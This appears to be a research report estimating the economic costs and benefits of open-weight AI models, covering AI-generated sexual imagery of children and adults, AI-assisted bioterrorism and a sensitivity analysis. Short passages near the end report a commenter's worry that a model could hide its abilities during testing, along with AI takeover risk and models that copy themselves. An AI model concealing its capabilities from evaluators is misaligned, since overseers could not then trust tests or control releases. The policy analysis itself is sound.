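Fake sexual images of real people, including children, are the harm most closely tied to downloadable image models, yet analyses of open release almost never put a dollar figure on it. Unlike a fraud victim, a child whose classmates share a fake nude has no monetary loss to report, and some of the people depicted never find out that the images exist.

Governments also have few estimates to offer. The UK Home Office minister Fleet (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was asked in June 2026 how much AI-enabled violence against women and girls costs in public funds, and answered that the cost was difficult to estimate because the scale of the offending was uncertain. This difficulty predates AI. ICMEC Australia's *Costs of OCSEA in Australia* (2024), a six-month review of online child sexual exploitation, concluded that researchers know far less about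 its costs than about its victims and offenders.

### What the counts measure

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds abuse images and gets them removed, confirmed 4,586 realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 1% of all the abuse images it recorded, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports another 6,310 in the following six months, about 40% more than in all of 2025. The number of AI-generated videos has grown faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026).

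The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from technology companies in the United States, publishes much larger numbers. The table combines the IWF's figures with those from NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* and *Generative AI (GAI)*.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports to NCMEC with any link to AI, 2025 | 1.5 million |
| The same, without Amazon's scans of AI training data | over 400,000 |
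| Reports of users making, altering or possessing such material with AI, or trying to | over 182,000 |
| Reports of users who had generated or possessed it | over 7,000 |
| AI images and videos confirmed by the IWF, 2025 | 8,029 |
| Victims of AI-generated material identified by NCMEC since 2023 | over 275 |

Multiplying a cost per victim by the number in the first row gives a total more than 5,000 times larger than using the last row. Neither row is the right count of victims, because Amazon's 1.1 million reports contained no usable information about a victim or an offender, and the 275 are only the victims NCMEC could identify. The IWF also warns that its image counts don't represent separate children, because some people generate large sets of images of the same child.

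Adults are also victims. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

### The part that open models play

Open image models suit this misuse because anyone can train them further on pictures of one person. The IWF says a user can make a LoRA, a small add-on file, from as few as 20 pictures in 15 minutes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for depicting identifiable people, with a total of nearly 15 million downloads. Of these variants, 96% targeted women. Not all of them are for making sexual images, but many have tags or descriptions that suggest this use.

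The same has since happened with video. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) concludes that a few open-weight models have become the dominant tools for making realistic sexual videos of people who did not consent. This supports the judgment by Kapoor and colleagues that the marginal risk is considerable here, and it is better evidence than anyone has for fraud.

It still doesn't show what share of the harm is attributable to a given release. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) describes face-swapping programs that have been freely available since 2017 and now support nearly 200 "nudifying" tools, so a new image model adds to a harm that already existed. Closed services can also cause large-scale harm. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from January 2026 that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of "undressed" images an hour. Because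 Grok is a closed service, X could still change it afterwards.

Official counts probably understate the share of this imagery made with open-weight models. Most reports to NCMEC come from online services, which can't see what a person generates on a home computer until that person uploads it somewhere.

### Cost-of-crime estimates

Governments often price crimes by adding up what each victim loses and what public services spend. The Home Office's *The economic and social cost of contact child sexual abuse* (2021), by Radakin, Scholes and colleagues, did this for children in England and Wales who suffered physical sexual abuse in the year to March 2019. The total over the victims' lifetimes was at least £10.1 billion, or about £89,200 for each of roughly 113,000 victims. Shaw's *Child sexual abuse is a ten-billion-pound problem* (2022) attributes about half of it to physical and emotional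 harm and 13% to lost output, with another £2 billion for safeguarding.

The number of victims is uncertain even for physical abuse. *The scale and nature of child sexual abuse* (Centre of Expertise on Child Sexual Abuse, 2026) now estimates at least 500,000 victims a year in England and Wales. At £89,200 per victim, the abuse would cost £44.6 billion. That total is probably too high, because part of the unit cost is each victim's share of fixed budgets, such as police spending, and that share shrinks as the number of victims grows.

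Giles, Alison and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the economic burden attributable to online only child sexual abuse offenders*, adapted the method to children whom adults groom or coerce entirely online. They excluded costs such as physical injury, assumed one victim per offender, and estimated the number of offenders in three ways.

| Basis for the number of offenders | Victims | Cost per victim | Lifetime cost |
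|---|---|---|---|
| Police records | 162 | £45,815 | £7.4m |
| Police records, scaled up for unreported abuse | 1,350 | £44,140 | £59.6m |
| Surveys in which adults admit to soliciting minors | 32,948 | £42,030 | £1.4bn |

The cost per victim barely changes, but the number of victims rises about 200-fold. All three rows also depend on an estimate that 2.9% of online groomers offend only online, which is based on six offenders in a sample of 206.

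This is the closest existing figure to a unit cost for synthetic images, but it is not a close match. It assumes, for example, that 25% of victims live in fear for 15 months and 20% have anxiety or panic attacks for three years. A child who never learns of a fake image suffers neither. The formula also leaves out the renewed suffering that survivors may experience when a stranger uses images of their past abuse to train a model.

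### Lifetime costs and the price of suffering

Other studies add up the financial costs over a victim's life. *The economic cost of child maltreatment in the UK* (Conti, Morris and colleagues, 2017) counts the costs of health care, social care, education, criminal justice and lost productivity. It leaves out emotional suffering, which makes the estimate easier to defend but unsuitable for fake images, where distress is likely to be most of the harm.

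The gap between financial and human costs can be estimated for child sexual abuse in general. IICSA, the public inquiry into child sexual abuse in England and Wales, cites work by the NSPCC, a children's charity, that put the financial cost to the UK at around £3 billion a year, including £2.7 billion in lost productivity. The charity separately estimated the human and emotional costs at £38 billion. An analyst who counted only the financial cost would miss about 93% of the total.

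### Laws with nothing in the benefits column

In 2025, the Home Office's *Economic Note 1008* assessed a proposed offense covering AI models adapted to produce child abuse images, along with three related measures. It estimated that all four would cost £28 million to £88 million over ten years. Officials expected the benefits to be significant but gave them no monetary value because they had no data on how much crime the measures would prevent.

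The note cites £89,200 to give a sense of scale, then says the figure can't be applied to images because victims suffer repeatedly as people reshare them. This repeated harm is a good reason to expect a different figure for images, but a weaker reason to give no figure at all.

Officials' central estimate for the AI-model offense is a cost of about £30,000 over the ten years, because they assumed that offenders would already face charges for making images and would at most serve different sentences. At the unit cost from Giles and colleagues, preventing harm to one child would offset that cost. Offsetting the highest estimate, about £400,000, would require preventing harm to nine children.

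Officials may also have underestimated the problem. They assumed that 0.02% of abuse material was AI-generated and that cases would grow by 36% a year for five years. The share would then still be below 0.1% if the amount of other material held steady. The IWF's figure for 2025 was already 1%, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the officials' figure counts web addresses and the IWF's counts images.

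### What courts and statutes award

Legislatures sometimes set an amount directly. US federal law lets victims of child sexual abuse material claim $150,000 without proving any particular loss. In *Doe v. Boland* (2012), an appeals court upheld a $300,000 award to two children after a lawyer altered ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. Nobody had physically abused the children, so a cost-of-crime estimate based on contact abuse would not have covered them.

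But $150,000 is an amount a legislature chose, perhaps partly to punish, rather than a measurement of harm. The method also values the harm at zero when an image depicts no real person, because nobody can sue.

Restitution, which a convicted offender pays to the victim, is hard to set because many offenders contribute to the same losses. In *Paroline v. United States* (2014), a woman sought about $3.4 million from a man who had possessed two images of her. The Supreme Court ruled that he owed only an amount that reflected his part in her losses, since thousands of other people had seen the images. Congress later set a minimum of $3,000 per offender in such cases. At that rate, more than 1,100 offenders would have to pay to cover her $3.4 million.

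Any fixed cost per victim looks odd when images of the same victim circulate repeatedly. NCMEC has seen images of one child 1.4 million times over 20 years. Divided by that many sightings, a cost of £45,815 per victim comes to about three pence per sighting.

### One group of children, five totals

Report Remove is a UK service that helps children get explicit images of themselves taken offline. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), it received 397 reports in 2025 from children who believed that someone had faked or altered the images. The table assumes each report came from a different child, converts dollars at $1.50 to the pound, and ignores inflation.

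| Method | Cost per child | Total for 397 children |
|---|---|---|
| Usual practice in UK impact assessments | none given | £0 |
| Online-only abuse, government's share (about 20%) | £9,200 | £3.6m |
| Online-only abuse, all costs | £45,815 | £18.2m |
| Contact abuse | £89,200 | £35.4m |
| US statutory damages | £100,000 | £39.7m |

Excluding the zero, the highest total is 11 times the lowest. The third row is probably the most sensible, because these children know about the images, as the victims in that study knew about their abuse. Its figure could still be too high for a child whose school dealt with the matter in a week, or too low for one whose images spread.

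To estimate a single release's share of the harm, an analyst needs the attribution chain. Suppose we guess that open models produced 60% of the images, that one model produced 25% of those, and that 20% of that model's images would not have existed without the release. The release then accounts for 3% of the harm, or about £550,000 of the £18.2 million.

The number of victims affects the total far more than the choice of method does. If the survey's 2.2% held in a country with 50 million adults, there would be 1.1 million victims, and at £45,815 each the total would be about £50 billion. That is surely an overestimate, because it applies the costs of a child coerced by a groomer to every adult victim and counts images made in any year. But even 1% of that figure is far more than any total in the table.

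The totals exclude images that depict no real person. Investigators still have to establish that no child is in danger, and the IWF says its analysts often recognize an image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. If ruling out a real child took two hours at £40 an hour, checking the 6,310 images from early 2026 would have cost about £500,000. The checks would also delay cases with real victims, and those delays could matter more than the wages.

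The IWF also believes that viewing such images raises the risk of contact abuse. If a release led to 100 more victims of contact abuse, the cost would rise by £8.9 million, using the Home Office's unit cost. There is no reliable estimate of how many more victims there would be, and the cost of their abuse could easily outweigh everything else in this entry.

### Should anyone price it?

Giles and colleagues acknowledge that costing this harm may seem "cold or reductive", but reply that a figure makes the damage to victims tangible. The more serious objection is that once the figure goes into a total, a large enough benefit can cancel it. Nagle and Yue's lowest estimate is that open models saved their users $350 million in 2025. At £45,815 per child, that saving would offset harm to about 5,000 children, a trade many people would reject at any price.

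The usual defense of the value of a statistical life is that it prices small risks spread over many people. That defense is weaker for sexual abuse imagery, because one person deliberately harms another.

The law is mostly consistent with the objectors' view. The EU's ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, has applied since December 2, 2026, regardless of how much customers would pay to keep the apps. Britain has also made it a crime to develop or supply such tools. An analyst can follow the same principle by leaving the customers' enjoyment out of the benefits, much as the UK government ignores a fraudster's gain.

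A ban on apps doesn't settle what to do about a general image model, which has many lawful uses but which strangers can adapt for abuse after its release. Robinson's warning about air pollution, that readers may treat a missing figure as zero, applies here too. For example, the Home Office's *Mandatory Reporting Duty for Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gave a headline figure of a £57.7 million net loss, which was the cost of the policy with no benefits counted.

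A price can also be useful when it is left out of the total. *Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that filtering training data and adding safeguards before release would make abuse substantially harder, though not impossible. If this work cost a developer £1 million, sparing 22 children would justify the expense, even at a unit cost that leaves out much of the harm. Used this way, the figure sets a minimum value for prevention, which savings from cheaper software cannot offset.

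## Expected damage from a catastrophic misuse

Unlike fraud and abuse imagery, deliberately starting an epidemic with an AI model's help has no recorded cases from which analysts can start. This entry therefore depends entirely on judgments about probability and severity. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) made the most explicit public calculation for open weights in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* He estimated that releasing the weights of models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He put the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, yet concluded that such releases would probably do more good than harm.

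### From a pandemic to a dollar figure

Greenblatt wrote just after Anthropic said it could not rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model had this ability. He thought other companies had similar models or soon would. The table shows his calculation.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 | "somewhat more than" 0.1% a year |
| Deaths in such a pandemic | about 30 million |
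| Expected deaths | about 100,000 a year |
| Value per life, including wider economic damage | $1m to $10m |
| Expected damage | $100bn to $1tn a year |
| Gain in GDP that would match it | about 0.1% to 1% |

The first two rows account for only part of the third. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths is 30,000 expected deaths, and reaching 100,000 through pandemics of that size alone would require a 0.33% chance. The remaining 70,000 must come from whatever "somewhat more than" adds and from worse outcomes. Greenblatt says that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed and that one attack could inspire others, but he gives no figures for either effect.

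In an invented example, a 0.15% annual chance of 30 million deaths adds 45,000 expected deaths per year, and a 0.01% annual chance of 550 million deaths adds another 55,000. More than half of the total then comes from the less likely event, and there is no data from which to estimate its probability.

A commenter compared Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths with deaths from past epidemics. By his estimate, epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023, equivalent to 2.36 million people in 2025. Greenblatt's figure would raise that by about 4%. The comparison makes his figure look less extreme but doesn't test it, because the historical deaths came from natural epidemics. Greenblatt replied that more formal models using expert surveys existed, but he thought they were not yet public.

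The last row of the table refers to world GDP, which is a little over $100 trillion. Greenblatt doubts that open weights add even 0.1% to it beyond what the same model would add as a closed service. The available evidence supports him. Nagle and Yue's highest estimate of what open models saved their users in 2025 is about 1% of the $100 billion at the bottom of his range. The benefits their estimate leaves out would have to be worth many times the measured savings for the total to reach $100 billion.

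### Compared with a well-guarded closed model

The estimate of 100,000 expected deaths a year is relative to a world in which nobody releases such a model with open weights and closed models have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons. The second condition did not clearly hold when Greenblatt wrote. He thought some closed models sold without such safeguards might already be capable enough, and put the chance for OpenAI's o3 at perhaps 35%. If safeguards on closed models prevented only half of these deaths, an open release would add 50,000 expected deaths a year.

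His figure also covers all open models at this level of ability rather than just one release. If an equally capable open model would have appeared four months later anyway, the first release accounts for about 33,000 expected deaths in total, valued at $33 billion to $333 billion.

A developer can also make the release less dangerous. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from the training data might cut the risk by half or two-thirds, although a determined attacker could later train the model on that material. Halving the risk would save 50,000 expected lives a year, worth at least $50 billion on his figures. He also thinks much better screening of synthetic DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk from models at this level. Screening would work against users of both open and closed models, so it would lower the damage attributable to open weights without any change in release policy.

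### How many people would try?

Few terrorists seem to want mass casualties. One commenter pointed out that the security expert Bruce Schneier had run a contest for plots in which terrorists do great damage with few resources. It produced plenty of ideas that didn't require biological weapons, yet terrorists have not carried out such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that the shortage of attackers reduces the risk substantially, but he was not confident that it would prevent a handful of slightly competent attempts, which would be enough to support his estimate.

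Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, makes the number of attackers an explicit part of the calculation. He notes that biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019. His model covers only individuals and very small groups who try to start an epidemic:

**Expected deaths per year = capable people × share who try × chance an attempt becomes an epidemic × deaths per epidemic**

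He estimates each factor from case studies, interviews and surveys, then repeats the estimate for an AI that coaches amateurs without any safeguards.

| | Without AI help | With unguarded AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 2.5m | 2.5m |
| Expected deaths per year, as reported | 2,000 | 14,000 |
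| Chance multiplied by average deaths | 3,750 | 26,250 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the chance of an epidemic only sevenfold, mainly because Righetti assumes that newly capable people are less likely than trained biologists to try to cause one. He assumes that three in 100 million people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering would try each year, and that this rate would double if AI made success more likely.

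Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths at $8.75 million each, or about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. That central figure is probably too low for a cost-benefit analysis, because the 2,000 and 14,000 deaths behind it appear to be medians from his simulations, and the median is well below the average for losses this heavy-tailed. Multiplying his chance of an epidemic by his average death toll gives 22,500 extra deaths, or $197 billion. The true average would be higher still, because his range for the chance of an epidemic extends much further above his central estimate than below it.

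In a more dangerous scenario, AI or other technology also helps attackers find deadlier viruses. Righetti reports about 50,000 extra deaths a year in this scenario, worth $440 billion, but the same multiplication gives about 126,000. Righetti's assumptions can therefore produce a figure as high as Greenblatt's 100,000, although Greenblatt was considering models that could not yet help much with developing new weapons.

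Righetti's estimate covers all AI before any safeguards, not open weights alone. The difference may be small in practice, because only open models would offer unguarded help if closed models had nearly perfect safeguards. If those safeguards were weaker, open weights would account for less of the increase.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed Righetti's work and made their own estimates. With AI's effect included, their median estimate rose from 2,000 deaths a year to 8,000. The median for the six experts alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000, a much smaller increase than Righetti estimated. They had all read his draft first, which probably pulled their answers toward his.

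In the model, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if 10% of science graduates become capable but the number of people who try doesn't change. They stay below 33,000 if the share of graduates who try rises to one in a million but ability doesn't change. If both happen, the total exceeds 100,000. Publicity could therefore matter as much as the AI models do, and Greenblatt acknowledges that even his own post might make the idea slightly more prominent.

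### What panels of experts expect

The largest survey on this question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, from 2025. It asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

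Most participants did not expect AI to pass that test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had passed it by April 2025. The 1.5% forecast is therefore the more relevant of the two. The mistake also suggests that the experts knew less about AI than about epidemics, so they may have misjudged how much such a model helps a real attacker.

One part of the survey comes close to isolating the effect of open weights. The experts' median forecast was 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% if governments required the most capable models to have closed weights, developers protected those models against jailbreaks, and DNA companies had to screen customers and orders.

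The drop of 0.85 percentage points measures all of these steps together. Jailbreak protections are of little use once people can download a model and remove them, so the first two steps belong together. Screening works whether or not the weights are open, so some of the drop doesn't depend on openness, and 0.85 points is a rough upper limit on the risk that open weights add in this scenario. At Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the limit is about 21,000 deaths a year, and at Greenblatt's 30 million it is 255,000. The survey is therefore compatible with Greenblatt's 100,000, but also with a figure many times smaller.

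*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks from AI over five years. For cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, they gave an average 21% chance (confidence interval 15.1% to 27.5%) of a catastrophe if companies and governments kept to their existing practices, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risk.

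A 21% risk over five years is about 4.6% a year if the risk is the same each year. This probability alone isn't enough to calculate expected damage, because the study defined a catastrophe as anything that killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable harm to society. At $10 million per death, a million deaths are valued at $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. The expected damage is $4.6 billion a year if every catastrophe only just meets the financial threshold, and $460 billion a year if every one kills a million people.

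The experts also gave all 24 risks at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, possibly because the scale encouraged high answers. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that participants may have had different mitigation policies in mind. The study is more useful for ranking risks than for estimating their monetary cost.

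| Source | What the estimate covers | Result | Isolates open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Open models that help amateurs | 100,000 deaths a year | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Epidemics that people cause | 1.25% a year, or 0.4% with mitigations | Partly |
| Righetti | Unguarded AI helping lone attackers | 12,000 extra deaths a year | No |
| Saeri and colleagues | Weapons and cyberattacks using any AI | 21% over five years | No |

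The only estimate that fully isolates the effect of open weights is one person's judgment. Greenblatt says he understands that experts in the field believe something similar.

### What a pandemic costs

The value Greenblatt puts on each death can be checked against the cost of COVID-19. Harvard Magazine's *Economic damages of pandemic estimated at $16 trillion* (2020) reports that the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated the cost to the United States at $16.2 trillion, or about 90% of a year's GDP. Their *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”* lists lost output as the largest part. The figure for deaths in the table is what remains after subtracting the other three from the total.

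| Cost to the United States | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost GDP, 2020 to 2030 | $7.6tn |
| Premature deaths | $4.4tn |
| Long-term health problems among survivors | $2.6tn |
| Mental health, one year | $1.6tn |
| Total | $16.2tn |

Deaths make up only about a quarter of the total, so counting only deaths multiplied by the value of a statistical life would miss most of the damage. By contrast, Righetti draws on studies of many epidemics and adds just $570,000 of economic damage to the $8.75 million for each death, an increase of less than 7%.

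Much of this disagreement is about lost output. The $7.6 trillion estimate comes from government projections made by July 2020 and covers a decade. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) puts the American loss at nearly 4% of GDP, or around $0.7 trillion for one year. If the economy recovered faster than the projections assumed, the $16.2 trillion estimate is too high.

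Jones also puts the US death toll at 1.3 million. Dividing the full $16.2 trillion by that number gives about $12.5 million per death, a little above the top of Greenblatt's range. The comparison is rough because Cutler and Summers made their estimate in 2020, long before the final toll was known.

A pandemic would kill people all over the world, however, and American values of a life are high for a global estimate. Righetti lists published values from $1.3 million up and marks $3 million as preferred for a global analysis, though he uses the American figure in his headline. At $3 million, Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths would cost $300 billion a year. His range of $1 million to $10 million looks reasonable, and the number of deaths is much less certain than the value assigned to each.

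There is no agreed death toll to assume for a repeat of COVID-19. Greenblatt uses 30 million, Righetti 20 million, and Jones a count of just over 7 million. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic is 0.1%, Jones's figure gives about 7,000 expected deaths a year, compared with 30,000 using Greenblatt's.

### Why Greenblatt would still accept the releases

On these figures alone, Greenblatt considers the releases harmful. He changes his verdict because of the larger danger that future AI systems able to do all human intellectual work could take control from people. He puts the chance of such a takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other AI-related causes at perhaps 20% of humanity.

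Greenblatt thinks open weights reduce this danger in two ways. Safety researchers outside the leading companies can retrain an open model however they like, study it without its safeguards, and examine its internal workings. Open models also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help against other threats such as an AI-assisted coup. He recognizes that open weights also increase the danger by helping outsiders make AI more powerful. He judges that the net benefit outweighs the loss of life, but he does not estimate the size of that benefit or its monetary value.

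A commenter thought the estimated benefit to research was too high. The commenter said safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest open models and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release small models and keep the largest closed, which would preserve most of the research benefit and delay the danger. Filtering biology out of a small model's training data would also cost less, because customers who wanted that knowledge would mostly be using larger models.

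Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large open models, and that better tools would make the largest ones more useful over time. But he accepted the benefit was very uncertain, and saw a substantial chance that further open models would hardly matter. If open models make almost no difference to safety research, most of the benefit that outweighs the 100,000 deaths disappears, leaving only the effect on public awareness.

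Another commenter worried that a model could hide its abilities during testing, leading a developer to release something far more dangerous than it realized. Greenblatt's verdict applies only up to a certain level of ability, so it depends on developers knowing roughly how capable their models are. He does insist that they test for this risk properly and make serious efforts to reduce it.

Despite his verdict, Greenblatt refuses to campaign for these releases, which he describes as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He also thinks that people who worry mainly about takeover should not campaign against them, partly because open models are popular and the fight would be politically damaging. He thinks a company that released such a model on its own authority would be acting aggressively, and he would be more comfortable if an impartial body, such as a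 representative citizens' assembly, made the decision.

He expects open release to become harmful once models can speed up AI research by about 50%, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He would see less reason to accept the deaths if governments and companies were likely to handle later risks well, or if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

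### Pricing a lower chance of extinction

Jones's work suggests a way to price the benefit that Greenblatt leaves unpriced. Jones uses a US value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the annual US GDP per person of about $85,000.

An analyst would apply the same price to the change in risk from an open release. Suppose a year of open releases lowered everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe from 20% to 19.999%. At the American value, that is worth $100 to each person, or about $820 billion across 8.2 billion people, which is close to the top of Greenblatt's range for the damage. If he is right about the size of the danger, a reduction this small would justify the releases. An equally small increase, from helping outsiders build more powerful AI, would roughly double their cost. Nobody can measure an effect this small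 or be sure of its direction.

Jones himself asks how much of its income a society should spend to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In his basic case the risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. He estimates that people would give up 60% of a year's GDP to get rid of the removable part altogether. Some spending is worthwhile if:

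**share of removable risk that one year's GDP eliminates × years of spending × willingness to pay > 1**

In the basic case this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so society should spend something. Jones calculates that the best amount is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best amount would be zero.

| Jones's assumptions | Best yearly spending |
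|---|---|
| Basic case | 15.8% of GDP |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Also valuing future people equal in number to those alive today | 29.5% |
| Average over 10 million random combinations | 8.1% |

The average includes about a third of the random combinations in which the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for these inputs himself, and there is no good evidence on how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. His model therefore puts a dollar value on lower risk but can't show whether releasing open weights lowers it.

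Greenblatt's 30% is also far too large a risk to value using a price based on small changes in risk. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 30% chance of death would be worth $3 million to each person, or about 35 years of American GDP per head, which most people could never pay. Even for a small change in risk, using this price means counting the loss of everyone as no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

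Replacement cost may give a lower and more useful figure for the research benefit. Suppose companies could give outside safety researchers secure access to closed models for $500 million a year, and the researchers could do the same work. The research benefit of open weights would then be worth at most $500 million a year, however much the research reduced the risk. This limit applies only if companies would actually provide the access, and it does not cover public awareness, which would be harder to buy.

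## How the total moves when the assumptions change

The figures from the earlier entries add up to a net loss of about $89 billion a year from open-weight models. That loss depends on one guess, the added chance of a pandemic. Without that guess, the total is a net gain of about $1.2 billion a year.

### An illustrative tally

The table compares a year with open-weight models to a year in which developers offer only closed ones. It covers all open models together, so it does not apply to a single release. It is only an illustration, because its entries cover different countries and several of the fractions are invented.

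| Entry | Calculation | Yearly value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' savings | Midpoint of $350m and $1.23bn | +$790m | Extrapolated |
| Access for outside researchers | Assumed cost of a substitute | +$500m | Guess |
| Fraud | $893m × 30% × 40% | −$107m | Reported losses, guessed shares |
| Ransomware on small companies | $156m × 30% × 40% | −$19m | Modeled losses, guessed shares |
| Fake sexual images of children | $27.3m × 60% × 50% | −$8m | Counted reports, borrowed unit cost, guessed shares |
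| Pandemic | 0.1% × 30 million deaths × $3m | −$90,000m | Guess |
| **Total** | | **−$88,844m** | |
| **Total without the pandemic** | | **+$1,156m** | |

In the fraud, ransomware and image rows, the first percentage is the share of the harm that involves open models. The second is the share of that open-model harm that would not have happened if only closed models existed. The pandemic row uses Greenblatt's probability and death toll with Righetti's preferred global value per life. It uses 30,000 expected deaths a year, below Greenblatt's final figure of 100,000.

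Every entry is at least partly an estimate. The savings figure is based on OpenRouter, which has a small share of the market. Nagle and Yue calculated that a mass switch to open models would have saved $104 million to $146 million on OpenRouter itself in 2025, so more than 99% of their $24.8 billion figure is extrapolation.

The table's estimates for the three smaller harms are too low for a worldwide total. The fraud row covers only complaints to the FBI, and the image row covers only 397 reports from British children. If these harms were ten times the table's estimates worldwide, together they would slightly exceed the benefits in the table.

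The tally of benefits is also incomplete. Tse and colleagues list four kinds: outside scrutiny of models, research, wider adoption and innovation, and the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories. The tally has partial figures for research and adoption and none for the other two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that without open weights, communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits. An estimate based on what current customers pay would mostly leave out the value of open weights to these communities. The tally also omits any effect on the risk of an AI takeover, which was Greenblatt's reason for accepting the releases.

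### How likely would a pandemic have to be?

An analyst who distrusts the 0.1% can calculate the break-even probability instead:

**Break-even probability = yearly benefit ÷ (deaths × value per life)**

The table does this for a pandemic that kills 30 million people, using the two ends of Greenblatt's range for the value of a life.

| Yearly benefit | At $10m per life | At $1m per life |
|---|---|---|
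| $350m (lowest realized savings) | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| $1.23bn (highest realized savings) | 0.0004% | 0.004% |
| $24.8bn (savings if users switched) | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| $110bn (about 0.1% of world GDP) | 0.04% | 0.4% |

If open weights add 0.1% a year to the chance of such a pandemic, the realized savings are far too small to justify releasing them. The 0.1% estimate is 24 to 860 times the break-even probabilities in the first two rows. Subtracting the $134 million of smaller harms from the benefit would lower the break-even probabilities, by 38% in the first row.

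Even the $24.8 billion is not enough, although it comes close at $1 million per life. At that value, it would be enough if the pandemic were smaller. With the 7 million deaths that Jones uses for COVID-19, the threshold rises to 0.35%.

A benefit of $110 billion would outweigh the damage if a life were valued at less than about $3.7 million, but Greenblatt doubts that open weights provide a benefit that large. For scale, Nagle and Yue cite Collis and Brynjolfsson's survey-based estimate that AI chatbots such as ChatGPT generate $97 billion in consumer surplus.

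### Changing one input at a time

The table ranks the inputs by how far each one moves the total from −$88.8 billion as it varies over its range and the others stay fixed. Some of the ranges come from earlier estimates and others are guesses.

| Input | Range tried | Net total | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of a pandemic | 0.001% to 0.85% | +$0.3bn to −$763.8bn | $764bn |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 2.5m to 100m | −$6.3bn to −$298.8bn | $293bn |
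| Value per life | $1m to $10m | −$28.8bn to −$298.8bn | $270bn |
| Research and other unmeasured benefits | $0 to $110bn | −$89.3bn to +$20.7bn | $110bn |
| Users' savings | $125m to $2.11bn | −$89.5bn to −$87.5bn | $2bn |
| Fraud due to open models | $36m to $1.25bn | −$88.8bn to −$90.0bn | $1.2bn |
| Fake sexual images | $0 to $225m | −$88.8bn to −$89.1bn | $0.2bn |
| Ransomware | $0 to $190m | −$88.8bn to −$89.0bn | $0.2bn |

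The 0.85% is the upper limit from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths. Applying it to an epidemic with 30 million deaths probably overstates the damage. But the chance of a pandemic would still rank first if the upper end were 0.4%.

The assumptions rank differently for models too weak to help anyone make a biological weapon. Without the pandemic row, the total starts at +$1.2 billion. Unmeasured benefits affect it most, followed by users' savings and fraud. In the worst fraud case, where 70% of AI fraud uses open models and victims notice only a fifth of it, the net gain shrinks to $13 million. Good fraud data is therefore necessary for weak models, though it would hardly change the total for dangerous ones.

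The calculation can also combine several of the guessed shares into one number. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates the harm from AI when anyone can use a model through a service, then multiplies it by an "exposure scalar" for other kinds of release. The scalar is 1 for a public service and can be higher for open weights. This is convenient, but the estimate of the harm added by open weights is very sensitive to the scalar. Only the part above 1 comes from openness, so raising the scalar from 1.1 to 1.2 doubles the added harm.

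### Changing everything at once

The table changes one assumption at a time, but several could be wrong at once. The chance of a pandemic, its death toll and the value per life are multiplied together, so if all three were wrong in the same direction, the total could be far above or below every figure in the table.

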